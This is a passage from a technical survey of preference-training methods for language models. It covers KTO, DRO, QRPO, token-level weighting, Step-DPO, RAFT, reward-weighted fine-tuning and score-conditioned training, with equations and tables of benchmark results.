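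The reference point explains only part of this advantage. Removing it lowered the maths score from 53.5% to 49.5%, while replacing KTO's curve with the $\log\sigma$ that DPO uses lowered it to 42.5%. The shape of the loss seems to matter more than the correction for the partition function, at least on this benchmark. However, Matrenok and colleagues cite results from SimPO's developers in which KTO did worse than both DPO and SimPO.

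KTO suits data labelled good or bad. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it to make reasoning models more factual. With numerical scores, developers have to choose a cut-off between good and bad, which discards the differences between scores on the same side unless they also give extreme scores more weight.

### Learning the threshold

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, keeps the numerical scores. It trains a second network, the value function $V_\varphi(x)$, to predict the threshold for each prompt while the policy learns:

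$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}(\theta,\varphi) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V_\varphi(x) - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the data covers every response that the reference model could give, this loss has a unique minimum, at which the policy is $\pi^*$ and the value function is $\beta\log Z(x)$. This is because, at zero loss, the policy's probability for each response is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta}$, and these probabilities sum to one only if $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$. The policy and value networks can therefore train separately without a rule to keep them consistent.

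Real datasets have far less coverage than this. If each prompt has only one response, the value function can memorise every score, which brings the loss to zero without changing the policy. To be useful, the value function has to learn from similar prompts what score to expect, so the method depends on how well it generalises. Errors also matter more when $\beta$ is small. Richemond and colleagues' bound on the resulting error in the policy's log-probabilities is proportional to $1/\beta$.

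When a prompt has two responses, the value function can be eliminated exactly, leaving the squared difference between the reward gap and the implicit reward gap. Distilled DPO and REBEL use this loss, so DRO's distinctive contribution is for prompts with a single response.

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models, an older family, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data was UltraFeedback, which has several responses per prompt, so the experiment doesn't cover data with only one response per prompt, where DRO is most needed. The judge, PaLM 2, preferred DRO's responses to KTO's 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one. However, KTO learned only whether each score was above the batch average, so DRO's advantage may come from using the actual scores, from its value function, or from both.

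Another test better isolates the effect of the threshold. DRO beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time with a separate value for each prompt, compared with 72.1% when all the prompts in a batch shared one value. This suggests that differences between prompts matter, as the theory predicts. The main drawback is that DRO needs a second network for the value function. When the policy and the value function shared one network, the win rate fell to 55.5%.

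### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues derive in three steps, avoids estimating the partition function by changing the reward to one whose partition function is known.

First, they write the partition function as an average over the reference model's responses:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

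This average depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed, not on the text of the responses. Sampling a few responses gives a poor estimate because the exponential makes rare high rewards dominate the average. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a reliable estimate takes more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt.

Second, they replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

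$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big]$$

A response at the 95th percentile has a quantile of 0.95. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale.

Third, they compute the partition function for this new reward. Since the quantiles are uniform, the average becomes a simple integral:

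$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

This value is the same for every prompt, so the method needs neither a second response nor a value function. The loss trains each implicit reward toward the quantile minus the threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z_q$ is about 2,200 and the threshold is 0.77. Dividing a target by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives the intended ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's:

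| Quantile of the response | Target implicit reward | Target probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.45 | −0.32 | 0.04 |

QRPO raises the probability of both responses in a pair at the 95th and 90th percentiles, but lowers the probability of both in a pair at the 50th and 45th. A loss that used only the quantile gap would treat the two pairs alike, because the gap is five percentile points in each.

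If the training responses come from the reference model, the targets imply that only the top 23% should gain probability at $\beta = 0.1$, and only the top 5% at $\beta = 0.01$. The best policy under QRPO is similar to sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest score, which is the best of 11 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Estimating the quantiles takes some computation before training, because the reference model must write between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt and the reward model must score them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of these scores that its own score equals or exceeds. This estimate is also noisy, but at typical values of $\beta$ it is much less noisy than an estimate of the original partition function.

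### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and a single round of REBEL, giving each method the same tuning budget. For chat, they used two models, two datasets, six ways of preparing the data and nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. The six preparations differed in whether the model first had SFT on the chosen responses, and in whether preference training used the dataset's responses or new ones from the model. They trained 225 models per method, including those for an experiment on LeetCode programming problems. They selected the best models using validation prompts and tested those models on separate prompts.

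The first four columns of results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last is the average share of test cases that the models' programs passed. Magpie-Air is a chat dataset with responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
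| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

With Llama, QRPO beat DPO by 2.9 points on Magpie-Air and 10.4 on UltraFeedback. With Mistral, it was about level with SimPO on both datasets and tied with DPO on UltraFeedback. The comparisons are careful by the standards of the field, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the model.

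QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on LeetCode, but this is only modest evidence that it is better, because the test set had about 110 problems and the standard deviations across three runs were 1.0 and 1.4 points. REBEL did worse than DPO, even though it used the size of each difference in pass rate and DPO used only the sign. Using more of the score therefore does not guarantee a better result.

Matrenok and colleagues obtained their chat results with surprisingly little information about the quantiles. On Magpie-Air, they used a single reference response per prompt, so every estimated quantile was either 1 or 0, depending on whether the training response scored at least as well as that one sample from the reference model. This is a yes-or-no label much like KTO's. Minimizing squared error fits the policy to the average label across similar examples, so the policy can still learn something about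 the underlying quantiles.

Using more reference responses helped steadily when the reference model had also written the training responses. It made little difference when a stronger model had written the training responses, because most of them outscored nearly all the reference responses.

The best chat results came from very weak regularisation, with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003. The threshold is then about 0.998, so a response should gain probability only if it outscores almost everything the reference model writes. Matrenok and colleagues found that training at such settings lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses and relied on the policy generalising to better ones. It is therefore hard to credit QRPO's best scores to targets that keep probability on good responses, although such targets are one of the main theoretical arguments for the method. Models improved quickly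 at first and later degraded sharply. For models that must perform many tasks, Matrenok and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ and several rounds of training, with a new reference model each time.

The comparison leaves out the other pointwise methods. Matrenok and colleagues excluded KTO because it departs from the KL-regularised objective and had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests. They excluded DRO because it trains two networks and has no public implementation. These reasons are reasonable, but without those methods the experiments don't show whether QRPO's quantiles work better than a learned threshold.

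### What the quantile discards

A quantile shows how a response ranks among the reference model's responses, but not how much better or worse it is. Suppose the reference model's responses to one prompt score between 7.0 and 7.2, and its responses to another score between 2 and 9. The highest-scoring response has a quantile of 1 in both cases, so at $\beta = 0.1$ QRPO trains the model to make it ten times as likely, even though the improvement on the first prompt is trivial. If the reward model is noisy, much of the ranking on the first prompt may be random.

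Quantiles also don't distinguish a response slightly better than everything the reference model writes from one that is far better. This becomes a bigger problem as the policy improves and most of its responses outscore the old reference model's, which is another reason to update the reference model between rounds.

Rescaling every prompt's scores in the same way also removes information about which prompts matter most. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, who differ only in which prompt they care about, would have identical quantiles. I think the impossibility theorem therefore applies to QRPO, even though it starts from numerical scores. Its threshold can distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, but only relative to the reference model's responses to that prompt.

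Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying a further function $f$ to the quantile, since the partition function is then $\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt$, which is still easy to compute. For instance, $f$ can make the rewards normally distributed instead of uniform. But the rewards still have the same distribution on every prompt, so $f$ can't restore the original differences. In preliminary tests, using the logarithm of the quantile made the results slightly worse.

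If a program marks answers only as right or wrong, many responses tie, so the quantiles take just two values and the formula for $Z_q$ no longer holds. Matrenok and colleagues derived a version that instead estimates how often the reference model earns each reward and computes the partition function from those frequencies, but they did not test it. On LeetCode, they used the share of test cases passed as the reward, which takes enough different values to treat as continuous.

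### Linking prompts that share a prefix

In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2026) handle the partition function differently. Their method, RAO, uses a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response and trains the policy offline toward these targets. It relies on a principle they call prefix consistency, which connects the partition functions of prompts that begin with the same text.

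The definition of the partition function shows why such connections exist. A language model treats the first token of its response, $a$, as part of the context for everything that follows, so the prompt plus that token is itself a longer prompt, $xa$. Grouping all possible responses by their first token gives

$$Z(x) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,Z(xa)$$

where each $Z(xa)$ averages the exponentiated rewards of the complete responses that start with $a$. The partition functions of related prompts are therefore not independent unknowns, and information about one constrains the others.

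According to Li and colleagues, prefix consistency lets RAO separate differences in the target rewards from the bias terms and use reward information across prompts as well as within them. They say it also prevents preferred responses from losing probability. In their experiments on several base models, RAO consistently outperformed existing direct alignment methods, the family that includes DPO. Unlike QRPO, RAO doesn't require a reward with a known distribution, but like Distilled DPO, it copies the reward model's mistakes.

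## Rewarding individual tokens and steps in preference training

A solution to a maths problem may contain three sound steps and one mistake, but a low score for the whole solution doesn't show where the mistake is. Working out which parts of a response led to its score is called credit assignment. DPO doesn't do this explicitly. Its gradient lowers the log-probability of every token in a rejected response with the same weight, whether or not the token contributed to the rejection.

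### What a token's implicit reward means

Like the log-probability of a response, its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

It is tempting to read $\hat r_t$ as a score for the quality of token $t$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it measures something else. For the best policy,

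$$\hat r_t = r_t + V(x,y_{\le t}) - V(x,y_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is any reward the token earns directly and $V$ is the value of the text so far, meaning the most reward the policy can expect from there on, less the KL penalty. Over a whole response the values cancel in sequence and leave the total reward minus $V(x)$, which is the familiar $\beta\log Z(x)$.

When the reward arrives only at the end, $r_t$ is zero for almost every token, and the implicit reward measures how much the token changed the chance of a good outcome. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a token raises the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from 10% to 50%, the best policy makes that token five times as likely as the reference model does, and its implicit reward is 0.16. A correct but routine token that leaves the chance at 50% has an implicit reward of zero.

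This reading has limits, because many token-level reward functions lead to the same best policy and the same preferences, so we can't tell from a trained policy which one is true. The equation also describes the best policy, while the DPO loss depends only on each response's total reward. For a single pair, the loss is the same however that total is divided among the tokens. A sensible division has to emerge across many pairs. For example, if a sound opening step appears as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel.

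There is some evidence that DPO's implicit rewards can identify which tokens are wrong. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. But this is a hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how accurate the rewards are in general. *Se-DPO* (2026) found only 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in DPO training and those with the largest late in training. The quality of a fixed token doesn't change during training, so at least one of those rankings must be a poor guide to it.

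### Weighting tokens by a contrast between two models

If some tokens matter more than others, the loss can give them more weight. Similar weights can go into supervised fine-tuning, but in preference training they apply to both responses. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^c\,\hat r_t^{\,c} - \sum_t w_t^r\,\hat r_t^{\,r} - \eta\Big)\Big]$$

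where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses. The term $\eta$ is the difference between the two responses' weighted KL divergences, and removing it made little difference. With every weight equal to 1 and no $\eta$, this is the DPO loss.

The weights come from two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which favours good responses, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones:

$$w_t = \exp\Big(\pm\,\text{clamp}\Big(\log\pi^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

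The sign is plus for chosen responses and minus for rejected ones, and the clamp limits extreme values. A token in a chosen response gets a high weight if $\pi^+$ assigns it a much higher probability than $\pi^-$ does, and a token in a rejected response gets a high weight if $\pi^-$ assigns it the much higher probability.

Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways: by prompting one model to be harmless or harmful, by running SFT separately on the chosen and the rejected responses, and by running DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped. The table gives the share of responses to adversarial prompts that a safety classifier judged safe, after training on a dataset of safety preferences.

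| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 81.2% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from prompts | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from SFT models | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| TIS-DPO, weights from DPO models | 96.7% | 98.7% |

Safety improved substantially, while helpfulness scores barely changed. The best version needs two extra DPO runs, but both use the original preference pairs, so the weights contain no new human judgments.

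The weights stay fixed throughout training. The shifting rankings in *Se-DPO*, which recomputes its weights as the policy changes, cast doubt on that choice. *GAW-PO* (2026) adjusts only the rejected response and keeps its weights between 0 and 1, so it can reduce DPO's penalty on a token but never increase it.

### A target for every possible next token

A weight changes how hard training pushes on the token that appears in the data. AlignDistil, a method from 2025, instead sets a target probability for every token that could have appeared there. It also uses a DPO model, $\pi^+$, and a model trained with the labels swapped, $\pi^-$. The target exaggerates the difference between them:

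$$\pi^{\text{target}}(a\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi^+(a\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi^+(a\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(a\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha_t}$$

The exponent $\alpha_t$ is larger where the two models disagree more about the next token. Training then minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the target at each position, with a coefficient $\beta_t$ that is inversely proportional to $\alpha_t$:

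$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi^{\text{target}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The offline version computes this loss along the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

This distillation is not quite equivalent to the KL-regularised objective with a DPO model's implicit reward in place of a reward model, although that equivalence is the usual justification for it. The target at each position has its own normalising constant, and the policy's choice of token affects which constants come later. Matching the targets one position at a time ignores that effect, which is the change in value from the equation above. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of other token-level methods, which typically divide a response-level preference among tokens without ensuring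 that the policy is optimal at each point in the text. Their method starts from a Bradley-Terry model of the choice between next tokens, though it still learns from ordinary preference pairs.

On Qwen2.5 1.5B, offline AlignDistil had a length-controlled win rate of 21.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.4% for DPO. On the older Qwen2 1.5B, the figures were 11.8% and 6.4%, but DPO reached 10.7% with $\beta$ lowered from its default to 0.01. Much of the gain on Qwen2.5 doesn't depend on treating tokens differently. Using an exponent of 1 at every position gave a win rate of 18.4%. Using 1.8 at every position gave 21.9%, slightly above the adaptive version, but made responses 50% longer than the adaptive exponent did.

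### Preferences over single reasoning steps

Both of these methods extract finer signals from existing preference pairs. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, collect new ones. Wrong solutions to maths problems often begin well, so they look for the first wrong step and train only on that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

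Here $s_{<k}$ is the run of correct steps before the mistake, $s_r$ is the wrong step and $s_c$ is a correct replacement. This is the DPO loss with a longer prompt and a shorter response. The data comes from a three-stage process:

1. The model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution in order and marks the first wrong step.
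3. The model continues several times from the last correct step. When a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen one.

One of their examples, condensed here to four steps, asks for the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and $2104$ leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The rejected solution goes as follows:

1. Write the condition as $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$.
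2. Subtract to get $x \equiv -2505$.
3. Add $12 \times 210$ to reach a positive number, giving 30. (This is wrong, because the sum is 15.)
4. Subtract 24 to get the answer, 6.

The correct answer is 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the log-probability of each rejected step at the start of training. In the middle column, the chosen solution begins with the same two steps.

| Rejected step | DPO, different opening | DPO, identical opening | Step-DPO |
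|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.5β | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (correct) | −0.5β | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5β | −0.5β | −0.5β |
| 4 (follows from 3) | −0.5β | −0.5β | 0 |

If the chosen solution words its opening differently, DPO pushes down two correct steps along with the wrong one. It also pushes down step 4, which applies correct arithmetic to a wrong number. If the openings are identical, their log-probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, and the correct steps are not penalized. Ordinary DPO with better-constructed pairs can therefore provide some of the benefit of a step-level method. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) take roughly this approach in *Step-Controlled DPO*. They generate wrong solutions that first go wrong at a chosen step, so nobody has to search for the error. Training on these solutions with DPO beat ordinary DPO on three models.

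With 10,000 step-level pairs, Step-DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition-style problems, from 61.7% to 64.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8% to 55.8%. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, the larger model scored 64.1% with Step-DPO and 62.5% with DPO, and the smaller one scored 55.8% with Step-DPO and 55.0% with DPO. The standard error of each score is about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's result is weak evidence.

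These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of working with steps, because the step-level pairs contain information about where each solution fails, which someone had to supply. Who writes the correct steps matters about as much as the choice of loss. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote them instead of the model itself. Lai and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's text being improbable under the model in training, which makes it harder to learn from.

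Step-DPO ignores everything after the first error. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses all the steps and scores each one with a process reward model.

### More signal or fewer tokens?

Step-DPO trains on a small part of each solution, and TIS-DPO reduces the influence of many tokens. Their benefit may come from training less on most tokens rather than from the reward signal. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) provides the clearest test of this possibility because it selects tokens without any outside reward or second model.

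ConfPO keeps only the tokens to which the policy gives a probability at or below the average for that response. It changes SimPO's implicit reward, an average log-probability, to cover only the selected tokens $S(y)$:

$$\hat r_{\text{Conf}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|S(y)|}\sum_{t\in S(y)}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The reasoning is that predictable tokens carry little information about preference. The second half of a common word is easy to predict from the first, while a wrong number in an answer is often unexpected. The selection covers about 40% of tokens at the start of training and stays below half.

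The control experiment trained on the same number of tokens chosen at random. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Tokens used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All (SimPO) | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random selection | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Low-probability tokens (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |

Updating fewer tokens is harmful in itself and helps only when the right tokens are selected. Training on just the high-probability tokens brought no improvement. When Yoon and colleagues used the successful selection with DPO as well, the win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama.

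The gains over SimPO are small, however, and were only 0.3 points on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Some of the difference may come from hyperparameter tuning, because the researchers trained SimPO with its published settings, while ConfPO worked best with a lower $\beta$ and a higher margin. Low-probability tokens also dominate the gradient even when training uses every token. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its raw score is one minus its probability, which is 0.8 for a token with probability 0.2 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. A random selection discards most of these influential tokens, which may be why it does so badly.

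*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a similar control to find which tokens carry the preference signal. A reward model's verdicts matched human labels 61.4% of the time after very common tokens were deleted from pairs of responses, but only 56.7% of the time after the same number of tokens were deleted at random. This supports the idea that a minority of tokens carries most of the signal, although it tests how a reward model scores text, not how a policy learns from it.

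The ablations of TIS-DPO show that its token weights matter, but not that the largest weights fall on the right tokens. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the share of safe responses on Llama 2 from 96.7% to 74.9%. Random weights lowered it to 21%, but Liu and colleagues drew them from the range −0.5 to 1.5. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. The estimated weights can also reach 4.5 in a chosen response but only 1.6 in a rejected one. That imbalance could raise the probability of chosen responses even if the largest weights fell on the wrong tokens. Shuffling the estimated weights within each response would preserve the imbalance and test whether their positions matter.

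Selecting tokens by their own probability also ignores their effect on later tokens, which the value equation suggests is important. *AlphaToken* (2026) scores tokens for their direct contribution to training and for their influence on later tokens. In preference training on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, using both scores worked better than using either alone, and the direct score was more useful.

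## Using scores to select, weight or label training responses

Developers can use scores to change the training data and leave the SFT or DPO loss almost as it is, whereas margins, target gaps and token weights all change the loss. They can use the scores to choose which responses the model trains on, to set how much each one counts, or to label the responses in the prompt.

### Keeping the best responses

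*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses scores only to select responses. The model generates $K$ responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT trains the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The trained model then generates the next batch.

With $K = 32$, RAFT raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.77 after SFT to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. Human raters preferred RAFT's response on 66 of 100 prompts and PPO's on 14. When PPO had a weaker KL penalty, the counts were 44 and 32. Because of memory limits, PPO updated only a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model.

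RAFT uses only the ranking of the responses, so rescaling the rewards changes nothing. But it ignores how much better the top response is than the others, and it keeps that response even when all of them are bad. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that adding strong noise to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than it hurt leave-one-out REINFORCE, because noise can change which response ranks first.

Selection is still a strong baseline when a program can check the answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. RAFT raised its average accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3%, close to PPO's 52.5% and above iterative DPO's 48.8%. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, reached 56.3%. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but training only on correct answers quickly made the model's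 responses less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

Selection can also remove harmful preference pairs. If the chosen response is worse than what the model already writes, DPO teaches the model to write worse, even though the label is correct. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the model write one response to each prompt before each pass through the data. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs scores this response and the chosen one. If the model's own response scores higher, the method drops the pair permanently. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the scores don't have to be comparable across prompts.

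Morimura and colleagues tested the filter on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using data in which the SFT model had written three quarters of the responses. GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's answers to the SFT model's 62.8% of the time on helpfulness prompts, compared with 54.3% for plain DPO. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason why the chosen responses matter so much. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $p_c$ and $p_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

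$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, this reduces to $p_c$, so DPO simply imitates the chosen responses.

Their experiments fit this account. On UltraFeedback, keeping the worst response to each prompt as the rejected one and improving the chosen one from the second-worst to the best raised the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and replaced the worst rejected response with the second-best, the win rate fell only to 33.6%. In another test, cutting the average reward gap from 3.54 to 1.92 without changing the chosen responses lowered the win rate by just 1.4 points. A developer with scores may therefore gain more by finding better chosen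 responses than by using the reward gap more precisely.

### Weighting responses by their reward

Selection gives every response a weight of one or zero, as *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out. Reward-weighted regression, a method from the 1990s and 2000s, instead weights each response by its reward. In each round, the current policy produces samples, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the weighted samples. If one response earns a reward of 8 and another earns 4, the probability of the first relative to the second doubles every round, which multiplies it by 1,024 after ten rounds. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proves that the process converges to an optimal policy, which puts all its probability on responses with the highest reward.

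Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derive weights for language models that allow a less extreme result. They start from $\pi^*$, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Only one part of this divergence depends on the policy, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over responses drawn from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but responses from the reference model will do if each has the weight $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which equals $e^{r/\beta}/Z$:

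$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the SFT loss with a weight on each response. The coefficient $\beta$ acts as a temperature. The table shows the weights for three responses to one prompt, rescaled to add up to one. The last column, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, estimates how many responses still influence training.

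| $\beta$ | Score 8.0 | Score 7.5 | Score 3.0 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain SFT) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.372 | 0.237 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.376 | 0.004 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.0 |

At high temperatures the method is ordinary SFT, which some researchers interpret as reinforcement learning with a crude reward. At low temperatures it becomes best-of-$K$ selection and magnifies scoring errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of half a point changes a weight by a factor of 148.

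The weights at $\beta = 1$ match the labels that InfoNCA would give these responses, but InfoNCA also subtracts the policy's own prediction, which pushes bad responses down. Weighted SFT pushes every response up, and a bad one loses probability only because others are pushed up more. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage, because with a negative weight the loss can fall without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, which makes training unstable.

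The weight still contains $Z(x)$, which Du and colleagues estimate from the responses in the same training batch. They multiply each exponentiated reward by the reference model's probability for that response and sum the results. As written, this estimate is doubtful because the reference model gives almost no probability to responses written for other prompts. A response's own term can therefore dominate the sum, and its reward then largely cancels out of its weight. The method scored 7.16% higher than DPO on average in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the improvement may not come from the weights that the derivation calls for.

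The derivation also assumes that the reference model generated the responses. If they came from another source, training moves the policy toward a reweighted version of the dataset instead.

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* uses the raw reward as the weight and reports large gains over both SFT on the highest-scoring conversations and DPO. Unlike exponential weights, raw weights change when every score shifts by the same amount. For the three responses above, the raw weights would be 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16, but adding ten points to every score would make them 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. Other methods learn the weights instead of computing them from scores.

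### Writing the score into the prompt

A third option is to train on both good and bad responses but tell the model which is which. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) sorts the model's responses by reward into five equal groups and puts a special token for each group in front of the prompt. The model then trains on all five groups with the usual language modelling loss and a KL penalty. Users get the best behaviour by putting the top group's token in front of their prompt.

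Lu, Welleck and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. Before training, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 52.0% of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, while PPO reduced it to 4.4%. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), developed at NVIDIA, uses several named attributes instead of one reward. A model trained on human ratings labels each response for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. SFT then trains the main model to write a response that fits the prompt and the labels, so users can request the mix of qualities they want.

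What can labels add to selection? Write $s$ for the score in the prompt. A model that learned the labelled data perfectly would give each response the probability

$$P(y\mid x,s) = \frac{P(s\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(s\mid x)}$$

A model trained on responses labelled with their scores would, when prompted with the top score, reproduce the top-scoring training responses in their original proportions. SFT on those responses alone would teach the same thing, so labelling does better only if the weaker responses teach the model something that carries over to the best ones.

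### Turning one scored pair into two

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, combine labels with DPO. They define a new reward that is highest when a response's score matches the score requested in the prompt, $g$:

$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Suppose response A scores 9 and response B scores 8. If the target score in the prompt is 9, A's reward is 0 and B's is −1. If the target is 8, the rewards are reversed. One scored pair therefore becomes two training pairs, with A preferred in the first and B in the second. The table also includes a pair of bad responses, C and D.

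| Score requested | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A (9) | B (8) |
| 8 | B (8) | A (9) |
| 1 | C (1) | D (0) |
| 0 | D (0) | C (1) |

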